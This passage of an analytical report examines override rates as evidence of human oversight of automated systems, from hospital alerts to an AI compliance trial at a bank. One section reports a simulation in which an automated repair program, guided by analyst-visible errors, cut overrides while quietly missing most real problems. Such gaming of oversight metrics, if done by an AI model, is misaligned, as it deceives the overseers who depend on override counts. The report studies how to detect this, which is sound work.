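But the real doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered, even though their override rate was almost exactly right. The 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a doctor who rejected every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time.

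These rates don't describe the whole hospital, because the researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed only modestly before they discussed their differences. They scored 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate, compared with 0.81 on the same scale for the experts on policy gaps. Poly and colleagues give much higher scores, between 0.79 and 0.97, for the 11 studies in their review that reported agreement.

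Park and colleagues also found that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but at least 155 of those were really overrides, because doctors had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then entered the same order again within 48 hours. The veterans' benefits log, by contrast, overcounted overrides. It contained about 56,100, of which the auditors excluded an estimated 5,400 because they couldn't match them to the final decision. Some processors had reversed an override before they finished the case.

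A lower override rate does not imply better overrides. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78% of these warnings, a lower rate than in Seoul, but reviewers judged only 85 of the 289 overrides they graded (29%) appropriate. In many of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had dropped temporarily, but the software treated the drop as lasting.

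A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 154 patients in Geneva in 2020 and 2021. In each case a doctor had overridden a warning that the patient's drugs could together disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, 138 (90%) had a heart tracing, the test that would reveal the problem. For three of them the tracing was abnormal, and the doctor changed the treatment.

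Probably not all 138 were responses to the alert, since this risk was the stated reason for only five of the tracings. The researchers didn't grade each override either, but they found that many needless alerts appeared because the software counted drugs that patients were allowed to take "as needed", whether or not they had taken any. Excluding those drugs would have prevented 72 of the 154 alerts.

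### Child-welfare screening

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scores each call's risk from 1 to 20. The staff decide which calls the county investigates. The tool labels the highest-risk calls as mandatory to investigate, but staff can decline to investigate them with a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the records held a higher number. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the scores shown to staff were correct or nearly correct, but some calls had been labelled mandatory by mistake.

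Staff declined to investigate 34% of all calls with a mandatory label, and 43% of those where the label was wrong. They were more likely to reject a wrong label than a correct one, but they still followed 57% of the wrong labels.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the calls that had scored too low and 15% of the rest. This suggests staff were picking out families who needed help, though nobody visited the families whose calls they declined.

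Staff could have produced these results without noticing that a score was wrong, because someone who ignored the score and read the file would also have investigated more of the calls that were scored too low. The study can't distinguish noticing an error from ignoring the score. Its main standard of correctness is the score the tool should have displayed, which is only a prediction.

Counting each override in the 34% as a system error would greatly overestimate how often the tool malfunctioned. Most scores were right, so staff probably rejected close to a third of the correct mandatory labels. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but the county never expected staff to follow the score every time, since they also had to consider what the caller said, recent investigations and the resources available.

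### What staff knew and who learned from it

In all four settings, staff could use information that the software lacked or had wrong, but the organisations handled the resulting overrides differently.

| | Information available to staff | What happened to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' benefits | The evidence in the claim, and current policy where the software was out of date | The VBA dropped routine reviews in 2019 |
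| Federal probation | Direct knowledge of the person, though some reasons repeated factors the tool had scored | Supervisors approved each one, and researchers later compared them with arrests |
| Hospital alerts | The patient's history with the drug, recent tests and plans for monitoring | Practice varied, and pharmacists reviewed overrides in at least one hospital |
| Child welfare | The call itself and the correct records | The county fixed the fault, but the study does not credit overrides with exposing it |

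Extra information helped most in Allegheny County, where staff could look up the records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts mattered, and question whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Probation officers also had extra information, but their revised risk levels predicted arrests less accurately than the tool's.

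A supervisor's approval doesn't guarantee a good override either. Supervisors had approved every probation override. Approval happens before anyone knows the outcome, so the officer and the supervisor learn little from it about whether their judgement is sound.

In January 2018, the VBA told its quality teams to review overrides and send feedback to the processors responsible. It removed the procedure 13 months later, after finding that the lists of overrides were hard to work with and that most overrides were correct. The later audit suggests that most overrides were correct overall, but that this was a poor reason to stop checking every type. Some staff told VA OIG that, because they received no criticism, they believed they were overriding correctly. One office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review. The VBA has promised to restart the reviews by the end of 2026.

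Reviewing overrides can also help individual cases. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of those recommendations. The reviews caught some problems that the alerts alone had not, but an override wasn't necessarily right just because a pharmacist recommended no change.

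Developers can use the reasons for overrides to improve the software. Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has tolerated the drug before, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* studies how to use this information to identify false alerts. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff compensated for a fault in the tool one call at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

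### How far the evidence applies to compliance

The veterans' benefits audit is the closest match to the task of comparing regulations with a bank's policies, because in both cases a reviewer can read the rule and the file. A compliance department could copy the audit's design by sampling overrides of each type and having an independent reviewer judge them against the rule. The audit's error rates are less useful to a bank because the VBA's software issues fixed warnings, while a language model can be wrong in many more ways and produces a written argument for its conclusion.

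Money-laundering alerts have more in common with hospital alerts, since most are false alarms. An analyst who dismisses 93% of them may be judging them correctly, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of either poor software or poor review. But a good override rate depends on the share of alerts that are real. Suppose a bank installs an AI system that removes most false alarms, so that half of the remaining alerts are real. If analysts dismissed real alerts as often as the doctors in Seoul overrode relevant ones, they would wrongly dismiss 27 of every 100 alerts, compared with 4 of every 100 in Seoul.

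The probation studies show why judging overrides by later events can be misleading. If an analyst escalates an alert that the system had marked for closure, and the bank then closes the customer's account, the account will show no more suspicious transactions whether or not the customer was laundering money. The studies also give banks a reason to count policy-driven overrides separately. If a bank requires analysts to escalate every alert about certain customers, it can learn very little from those overrides about the analysts' judgement or the system's accuracy.

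The encouraging results from Allegheny County are the hardest to apply to AI compliance review. The tool's errors there came from its inputs, and staff could find the right figures in the records. On L1 AML Bench, by contrast, most models made wrong decisions mainly because they misjudged evidence they had retrieved correctly. An analyst who checks the records behind such a decision will find that they match the draft, and has to reconsider what the evidence means. That takes practice investigating alerts without a draft, which analysts hired after the AI system arrives may never get.

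## Trust, calibration and how analysts adapt

Analyst adaptation is any change in how analysts check, judge or record a system's outputs that comes from working with the system. For example, an analyst may open every source document in the first week with a new system, but six months later may open only those behind findings that look odd. Adaptation can lower the override rate even when the system hasn't changed, and some kinds are good for the firm.

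### Trust and reliance

Analysts trust the system when they expect it to be right, and rely on it when they act on its output without checking. An analyst with 60 alerts to close and time to investigate 30 will accept some drafts without trusting them. Another may trust the system completely and still check everything because the bank's rules require it. Asking analysts how much they trust the system is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they check.

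Confidence calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is well calibrated, 90% of the findings it marks as 90% certain are real. Trust calibration is how closely analysts' reliance on the system matches its reliability. A firm can have good confidence calibration and bad trust calibration, for example if the scores are accurate but analysts ignore them.

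Analysts can rely on a system too little as well as too much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shows this. First, 528 members of the public did timed addition and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

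About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models at equally low rates. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

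The models influenced professionals' choices even though the professionals rejected nearly half of such clear recommendations. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who saw the fair model's grades, while those who saw the generic model's grades favoured men. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that human oversight is working well, because a biased system can still influence decisions a good deal.

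Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it is less relevant to a bank whose analysts accept nearly all of the AI's findings. The stakes were also only a few euros, and in later interviews participants complained that they had no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Without feedback, it is hard to see how anyone could learn how far to rely on a system.

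### Splitting the override rate by confidence

If a system attaches a confidence score to each finding, a firm can in principle check the scores by calculating the override rate at each confidence level. If analysts reject 12% of the findings that the system marked as 95% certain, and most of those rejections are right, the system is overconfident.

The check can fail badly if analysts see the scores. Suppose a system marks half its findings as 95% certain and half as 60% certain. The 60% score is accurate, but 15% of the "95% certain" findings are wrong, three times as many as the score implies. As in the earlier example, analysts who check findings override 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones.

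| | Marked 95% certain | Marked 60% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate the score implies | 5% | 40% |
| True error rate | 15% | 40% |
| Override rate when analysts can't see the score and check 80% of each group | 12% | 30% |
| Override rate when analysts see the score and check 30% and 100% | 5% | 37% |

When analysts see the confidence scores, their override rates almost match the error rates that the scores imply, but only because they skip most of the high-confidence findings. About 11% of high-confidence findings are wrong and survive review, compared with 4% when the score is hidden. Judged by override rates, the system still looks well calibrated, and a manager might reasonably decide to let it act alone above 95%.

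It makes sense for a busy analyst to follow the score. It is often the only quick clue to which findings deserve time, and under the expected-cost rule, findings that are less likely to be wrong also get less review. But the firm makes a mistake if it treats the resulting overrides as independent evidence that the scores are accurate.

Splitting the override rate by confidence band is more useful for following changes over time. When a well-calibrated system improves, more of its findings receive high scores, but the error rate at each score stays the same, because 90% confidence still means that one finding in ten is wrong. A real improvement should lower the overall override rate mainly by moving findings into higher bands. If the rate falls within every band while the mix of scores stays the same, either the system has become underconfident or the analysts have changed. A new model version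 can change the calibration, so this comparison works best within a single version.

### Learning and attention

Some adaptation is learning. After a few hundred findings, an analyst may know that the system never misquotes a regulation but often overlooks duties that the text only implies. The analyst then stops checking quotations and spends that time looking for implied duties. Overrides may fall a little, partly because the analyst no longer rejects wording that is unusual but correct. This adaptation is harmless as long as the system's strengths and weaknesses stay the same.

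Analysts may also check all kinds of findings less. The standard explanation comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this account, people check less because their attention is limited and a task that a machine usually does well is the obvious place to save it, not necessarily because they are lazy or careless.

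Compliance analysts work in these conditions, with a long queue, several screens and a system that is usually right. Experience doesn't keep them vigilant. Ghanem, citing the same review, reports that experts lost their vigilance because the automation was reliably right, and recovered it when its reliability varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as closely related, with attention central to both. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. A compliance analyst might escalate an innocent customer because the draft recommended it (commission), or glance at a cleared item and miss a problem (omission).

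### Drafts that anchor judgement

An analyst can read every document and still miss an error because the draft has already influenced how they interpret the documents. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to shift towards the first answer they see.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment presented in October 2025. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, using simulated AI recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias. Their choices mirrored the bias even when it was moderate. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) gives a rate of agreement far above the 55% in the European study.

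The tasks may explain some of the difference. The American participants chose between equally qualified applicants, so nothing in an individual file showed that the recommendation was wrong. The European professionals had to state which characteristics they preferred before seeing any grades, and may have stuck to those preferences. Neither experiment followed people for months, so the results show how strongly advice can influence someone at first but can't show how that influence grows.

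Borderline severity ratings pose a similar problem in compliance. If a system tends to rate gaps in one business line as "moderate" when "major" would be equally defensible, an analyst has no strong reason to override any single rating. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many ratings, and by then the bank may have sent a whole class of gaps to lighter review.

Anchoring also makes the reviewer's check less independent. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. To measure this loss of independence, Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose an analyst misses 20% of the mistakes a colleague planted among the findings, but 50% of the system's real mistakes.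 The ratio is 2.5, whereas an independent reviewer's would be about 1.

A high ratio could mean that the draft anchored the analyst, or that the system's real mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones. To separate these explanations, the firm would also need to know how often analysts miss the same mistakes when they judge the item before seeing the draft.

### The price of an override

Most review software makes it easier to agree than to disagree. If an override form takes ten minutes, an analyst who makes five overrides a day spends 50 minutes on forms, while a colleague who accepts everything spends none. The analyst gets nothing for this extra work, though each correction may gain the firm thousands of dollars.

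Some of the overrides that disappear were not worth making, such as those where analysts rewrote drafts in their preferred style. But the same form also discourages an analyst who is 60% sure that an alert is misjudged, and a 60% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth far more than the ten minutes the form takes.

Auditors need written reasons to judge whether overrides were correct, so a firm can't easily remove the form. It could instead start asking for a short reason on a random share of acceptances. Agreeing would then also take some effort, and the firm would learn something about why analysts agree.

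### Standards and skills

Over a longer period, analysts may come to agree with the system, rather than suppress their disagreement, because their own standards have changed. An analyst who has read a thousand drafts that rate a missing reassessment clause "moderate" may start to rate it "moderate" without seeing a draft.

Analysts differ from one another, and adopting the system's standard can improve their work by making their decisions more consistent. But if the system rates a type of clause too leniently, they will all make the same mistake, and a second opinion from a colleague won't reveal it. The firm needs to compare ratings with a written standard or with the judgement of people who haven't worked with the system.

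Analysts may also lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

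All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so a real loss of skill within three months is hard to believe. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the Polish doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, which would mean they still had the skill but applied it less carefully. The researchers mention a similar result in breast screening, where doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

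Other things changed as well. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres performed almost twice as many of the examinations under study in the second period. With the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before it arrived, even though such software raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Busier clinics, patients with fewer growths or less attentive doctors could have lowered detection both with and without the software. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

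Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After |
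|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, though its own interval reaches 0.89. The less experienced doctors did better with the software but kept almost none of the gain afterwards, once the comparison was adjusted for differences between the doctors. This last result is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

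The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. Doctors may relax more easily on an unassisted day if the software will be back tomorrow. If so, the Polish arrangement is closer to that of a compliance team that works without its system only during outages.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that predates the Norwegian trial, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The evidence that experienced people quickly lose skills is therefore weak. Neither study tested people who had learned the job with AI from the start, and spotting a polyp is a different skill from deciding whether a customer's explanation makes sense.

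### Traces in the data

All of these changes can lower the override rate, but they affect other records differently.

| Change | What a firm would see | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts learn where the system is reliable | Checks move towards error-prone types of finding, and analysts override more of what they check | No, until the system or its inputs change |
| Analysts check less | Shorter reviews and fewer opened documents, even on difficult items | Yes, unless errors have become rare |
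| The draft anchors judgement | Normal review times, but more disagreement when analysts judge before they see the draft | Yes |
| Overriding takes more effort | A sudden drop when the form changes, with small corrections disappearing first and perhaps more escalations | Depends on which overrides disappear |
| Analysts adopt the system's standards | Experienced users agree with the system even when they judge first, but newcomers and outside experts do not | Only if the system's standards are worse |
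| Analysts lose practice | Slower or less accurate work when the system is off | Yes |

A firm can look for less checking, better-targeted checking and burdensome overrides in the logs of most review software. Anchoring, borrowed standards and lost practice are harder to see because analysts still open the files and spend the usual time on them. To find these, the firm needs people to judge some items without the system's help.

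Several changes usually happen together, and timing can help tell their effects apart. If overrides start to drop on the date a new form or quota takes effect, the drop probably has little to do with the model. Learning and anchoring have no such date, and both can begin in an analyst's first week.

### Systems tuned to avoid overrides

A system can also change in response to analysts. Developers often train a system on overrides or use them to measure its success, but this improves the system only if overrides are a representative sample of its errors. When analysts review mainly the findings a system raises, they rarely see the violations it misses, so the easiest way to reduce overrides is to raise fewer findings.

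*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated this in credit compliance. The simulated check either flags or clears alerts about a company's owners. Each alert combines a name match, such as an official designation or bad press, with a chain of ownership. Analysts review every flagged alert but only 5% of cleared ones.

Partway through, the supervisor reinterprets the rule. In one version, the 25% ownership threshold now applies to the owner's effective stake, so someone who owns half of a company that holds 40% of the borrower has a stake of 20% and no longer counts. The old check looks only at the first link in the ownership chain, so it now raises too many flags. A program searches for edits to fix it.

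In one run, the program's first proposal was to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. On a set of past cases, this would have removed 287 false positives and added four. It would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong by clearing designated owners whose stakes were above the threshold. Analysts would have seen very few of these mistakes because they audit only one in 20 cleared items.

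The edit never took effect because every proposal first had to pass a test on past cases relabelled under the new rule. A proposal had to reduce the type of error it targeted by a statistically reliable amount, and it could make no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers wrong. The edit met the first condition but not the second. After 21 rejected edits, the program began trying replacements for the whole check. The fifth replacement, which calculated the effective stake correctly, passed because it cut the false-positive rate by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31% of previously correct answers wrong.

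Akhtyamov also ran the simulation without this test, accepting any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. Across 90 runs, the program made 550 changes, and 309 of them increased the true number of errors. In 49 of the runs, the final check missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

The harm was worst when the supervisor narrowed the kinds of name match that count. In one such set of runs, bad press alone no longer justified a flag. The table applies the average rates from those runs to the 3,450 alerts in each run's final evaluation.

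| | False alarms | Real problems flagged | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old check, not repaired | 820 | 1,205 | 22 |
| Correct repair | 44 | 1,205 | 22 |
| Repair guided by visible errors | 44 | 249 | 978 |

If analysts reject every false alarm, they log 44 overrides after either repair, down from 820, so a manager who counted overrides would think the two repairs were equally good. The override rate on flags helps a little, because it is about 4% after the correct repair and 15% after the bad one. But 15% is still far below the original 40%, and a manager who couldn't compare it with the correct repair would probably think the bad repair had worked.

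The simulation demonstrates how the problem arises but doesn't measure how common it is. The data were synthetic, a simple search program rather than a language model proposed the edits, and the list of possible replacements already contained the right answer. The test also needs reliable labels. When past cases kept their labels from the old rule, the test rejected all 8,490 proposals, including correct ones. Somebody therefore has to write the new rule precisely enough for software to relabel old cases, which is much easier for an ownership threshold than for "suspicious" behaviour. Even with good labels, the 0.5% limit blocked the correct repair in half the runs of the hardest version, while a 1% limit let it through every time.

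Some designs for graduated autonomy use the same feedback both to steer the system and to decide whether to give it more autonomy. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that gains autonomy on a skill when people correct it less often than they did three periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorises the change. If a validated quality score is available, the system must pass that too. The system also stores people's corrections and acceptances as examples for future outputs, all at full weight, so an acceptance given without reading the output counts as much as a considered one.

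Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting known mistakes. These safeguards matter a lot because the design withdraws autonomy automatically when corrections become too frequent, which can't happen if reviewers stop checking, however bad the outputs are. The other automatic trigger, unfamiliar inputs, would not detect a system that had got worse at familiar work.

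### When checking less is rational

A system that has been right for a year deserves less checking than a new one. The expected-cost rule leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, reviewing a minor finding of a reliable type cost $40 and saved $16, so analysts who kept checking such findings as closely as they did in the first week would waste the firm's money. A fall in checking therefore isn't in itself a sign of automation bias.

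But the analyst saves time by checking less, while the firm bears most of the loss from a missed error. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of AI in recruitment, argues that as AI gets better, the people overseeing it have a stronger incentive to leave the decision to it. The combined result can then get worse. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 12% to 6%, and analysts respond by checking 40% of outputs instead of 80%. If they still catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check, the share of outputs that are wrong after review rises from 3.4% to 3.8%, while the override rate falls from 10% to about 3%.

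Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI may sometimes perform best together when the AI is of lower quality. Choosing a worse system would be a strange policy for a bank, because that system would also miss more problems among the items that no analyst sees. It makes more sense to keep the better system and control where analysts direct their attention.

Checking less is safe only if analysts still check the outputs that are likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, analysts who chose well halved their checking without letting more errors through. But analysts left to decide for themselves may check less on the longest files or the outputs with the highest confidence scores, and neither length nor high confidence is a reliable sign that an output is right.

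The firm also needs a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the analysts' own overrides. Otherwise, analysts who find few errors check less, and so find even fewer. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs a week, a vendor's update raises its error rate from 1% to 5%, and analysts catch 90% of the errors in the outputs they check. An analyst who checks everything would find four or five errors in the first week, enough to notice the change. An analyst who checks ten outputs a week at random has a 63% chance of finding none in the first week and a 16% chance of finding none in four weeks. By then the system has made about 20 errors, and about 18 have gone uncaught.

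For these reasons the firm, not individual analysts, should decide when to check less, and should do so openly. If it formally removes a type of finding from review, it can audit a random sample of those findings and reverse the decision when the system changes. When analysts quietly check less on their own, the log still records every output as reviewed by a person, and nobody knows that the system has more autonomy.

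## A bank trial with a falling override rate

In the ComplianceNLP trial, Guo and colleagues reported both the bank's override rate and how much of the system's work analysts re-verified. Over four months, the override rate fell from 11.4% to 6.1%, while the re-verification rate fell from 78% to 23%. Because analysts were checking so much less, the lower override rate can't show whether the system got better, and on its own it isn't a good reason to give the system more autonomy.

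### The trial

ComplianceNLP covers US securities rules, MiFID II and the Basel III standards for bank capital and liquidity, which together produce about half of each year's regulatory updates. From October 2025 to January 2026, it processed 9,847 updates at one financial institution alongside the usual manual process. Twelve analysts in three teams took part, and people reviewed every output.

The system raised 1,243 findings. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of them and rejected the other 116. The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, and the system caught 24 confirmed gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged.

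In a smaller timed study, each analyst worked through eight updates both by hand and with the system. Updates took an average of 47 minutes by hand and 12 with the system, and the two methods led to the same conclusion for 89 of the 96 updates. Memory may partly explain the agreement, since analysts judged each update twice. They also knew when they were using the system.

The bank ran the system at a cut-off chosen to miss as little as possible. On test data, moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.45 raised recall on full gaps from 79.8% to 91.2% and lowered precision from 83.2% to 72.8%. Guo and colleagues expected this to reduce missed obligations from 2.1 to 0.7 per 100-page document and increase false alerts from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. (As noted earlier, the direction of this trade-off is hard to reconcile with their published rule.) Analysts accepted the extra false alerts because a single missed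 gap badly damaged their confidence in the system.

### Where the savings come from

The trial was the second of four phases. The first was six months of offline development and testing, and the last two gradually withdraw human review.

| | What people review | Technology per month | Analysts per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process | Everything, by hand | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
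| Phase 2 (the trial) | Every output | $11,200 | $37,000 | $48,200 |
| Phase 3 (planned for the third quarter of 2026) | Fewer low-severity findings | $11,200 | $22,000 | $33,200 |
| Phase 4 (planned for early 2027) | Critical and major findings only | $11,200 | $9,000 | $20,200 |

While analysts review everything, the system costs 7% more than the manual process. The projected savings of 26% and then 55% come entirely from analysts doing less, so the financial case for the system depends on evidence that the bank can safely cut review.

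The analyst costs are also hard to reconcile with the time savings. After the timed study, the time per update settled at 15 minutes, about a third of the manual time. That should have cut the analyst costs from $45,000 to roughly $14,000. Guo and colleagues put them at $37,000 because people still review every output, but the 15 minutes presumably already includes that review.

### Better results every month

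| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88.2% | 89.9% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Estimated recall | 94.1% | 95.3% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Override rate | 11.4% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Re-verification rate | 78% | Not given | Not given | 23% |
| Minutes per update | 22 | Not given | Not given | 12 |

All three performance measures improved every month. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trends "may partially reflect changes in regulatory update difficulty distribution or analyst adaptation", but they don't estimate how much.

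Chance could also be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. If the bank calculated the override rate from about 310 findings a month, a drop from 11.4% to 6.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rise in precision or in recall, taken alone, could plausibly be noise.

The override rate for the whole trial was 8.3%, but the paper never states its denominator. The 1,243 findings fit better than the 9,847 updates, although they imply about 103 overrides, slightly fewer than the 116 findings analysts rejected. If the denominator is all the updates, analysts made about 817 overrides, and most of those must have been something other than rejected findings, such as changed severity ratings.

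Less checking seems to account for most of the later gain in speed. If each re-verification took the same time throughout the trial, the drop from 22 to 12 minutes per update implies that re-verification took about 18 minutes and everything else about 8. If analysts had still re-verified 78% of outputs in month 4, they would then have needed 22 minutes per update, making them about twice as fast as working by hand rather than four times as fast.

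### What the unchecked outputs could hide

If analysts overrode only outputs they had re-verified, they overrode 14.6% of those outputs in month 1 (11.4 divided by 78) and 26.5% in month 4 (6.1 divided by 23). By this measure, the system's results got worse. Guo and colleagues don't make this calculation, and they don't confirm that the override and re-verification rates share a denominator, which the calculation requires.

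Their figures also allow a cruder calculation that doesn't require guessing about the outputs analysts skipped. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the general method, which economists call partial identification. When some outcomes are missing, the researcher calculates the answer using the most and then the least favourable values those outcomes could have, and reports the range.

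In month 1, analysts did not re-verify 22% of outputs. If they had, the override rate could have been anywhere from 11.4%, if they overrode none of those outputs, to 33.4%, if they overrode all of them. In month 4, analysts did not re-verify 77% of outputs.

| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported override rate | 11.4% | 6.1% |
| Overrides per re-verified output | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| Lowest possible rate if analysts had checked everything | 11.4% | 6.1% |
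| Highest possible rate if analysts had checked everything | 33.4% | 83.1% |

The ranges overlap too much to show whether the rate under full checking rose or fell. More months of the same data would not help, because each range is as wide as the share of outputs that nobody re-verified, however many outputs there are. Manski notes that many researchers dislike such wide ranges and prefer to assume that missing data resemble the data they have. Here, that would mean taking 14.6% and 26.5% as the rates for all outputs and concluding that the system got much worse.

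The 83.1% is not believable either. A more useful figure is the override rate on skipped outputs at which the system's performance would have stayed the same. Assuming that rate was equal in both months, it is about 9.6%, which brings the total override rate to 13.5% in both month 1 and month 4. The results improved if analysts would have rejected less than 9.6% of what they skipped, and got worse if they would have rejected more.

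It is plausible that analysts would have rejected 9.6% of the outputs they skipped. That is lower than the share of re-verified outputs they overrode in either month, as one would expect if they skipped the easier ones. If the figure is right, the whole fall in the override rate came from less checking, and the share of all outputs that analysts would have rejected but let through rose from about 2% to about 7% by month 4. It is equally plausible that only 2% or 3% of the skipped outputs deserved rejection and that the system had improved.

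These estimates assume that analysts either fully re-verified an output or didn't check it at all, which is too simple. Guo and colleagues call the 78% a "full" re-verification rate, so analysts may have skimmed the other outputs and overridden some of them. That would make the 26.5% too high, but it wouldn't narrow the range by itself.

### Why rising precision is weak support

Precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, but this is not independent evidence that the system improved, because the trial counted a finding as correct when an analyst confirmed it. If an analyst accepts a false finding without checking it, the log records a confirmed gap instead of an override, so measured precision rises as the override rate falls.

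The figures fit this closely. Over the four months, analysts rejected 11.8%, 10.1%, 8.2% and 7.6% of findings, and the override rates were 11.4%, 9.1%, 7.2% and 6.1%. These are almost the same measurement, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

Two experiments suggest that a system can score higher when the people who supply the correct answers have seen its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some workers saw suggestions from a language model, and others worked alone. The model scored significantly higher against the majority labels of workers who had seen its suggestions than against those of workers who had not.

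*The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar effect among expert annotators, whose agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Labelling conversations is more subjective than comparing a policy with a regulation, so the effect at the bank was probably smaller.

The bank's analysts confirmed a larger share of findings than the test results would predict. At the 0.45 cut-off, 72.8% of the full gaps that the system reported on test data were real, compared with 86.1% in the trial. Real gaps were also much rarer in the trial, which would normally lower precision. Half the test pairs contained a gap, but the trial turned up fewer than 1,200 known gaps in 9,847 updates. At the expected rate of 3.7 false alerts a day, the system would have produced about 455 over the four months, but analysts rejected only 116 findings.

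Guo and colleagues attribute the better results to real gaps involving more explicit wording than the test cases. This is plausible, but the results would also look better if analysts were confirming findings too leniently. Only a fresh judgement of a sample of confirmed findings could distinguish the two explanations.

### Recall and the manual process

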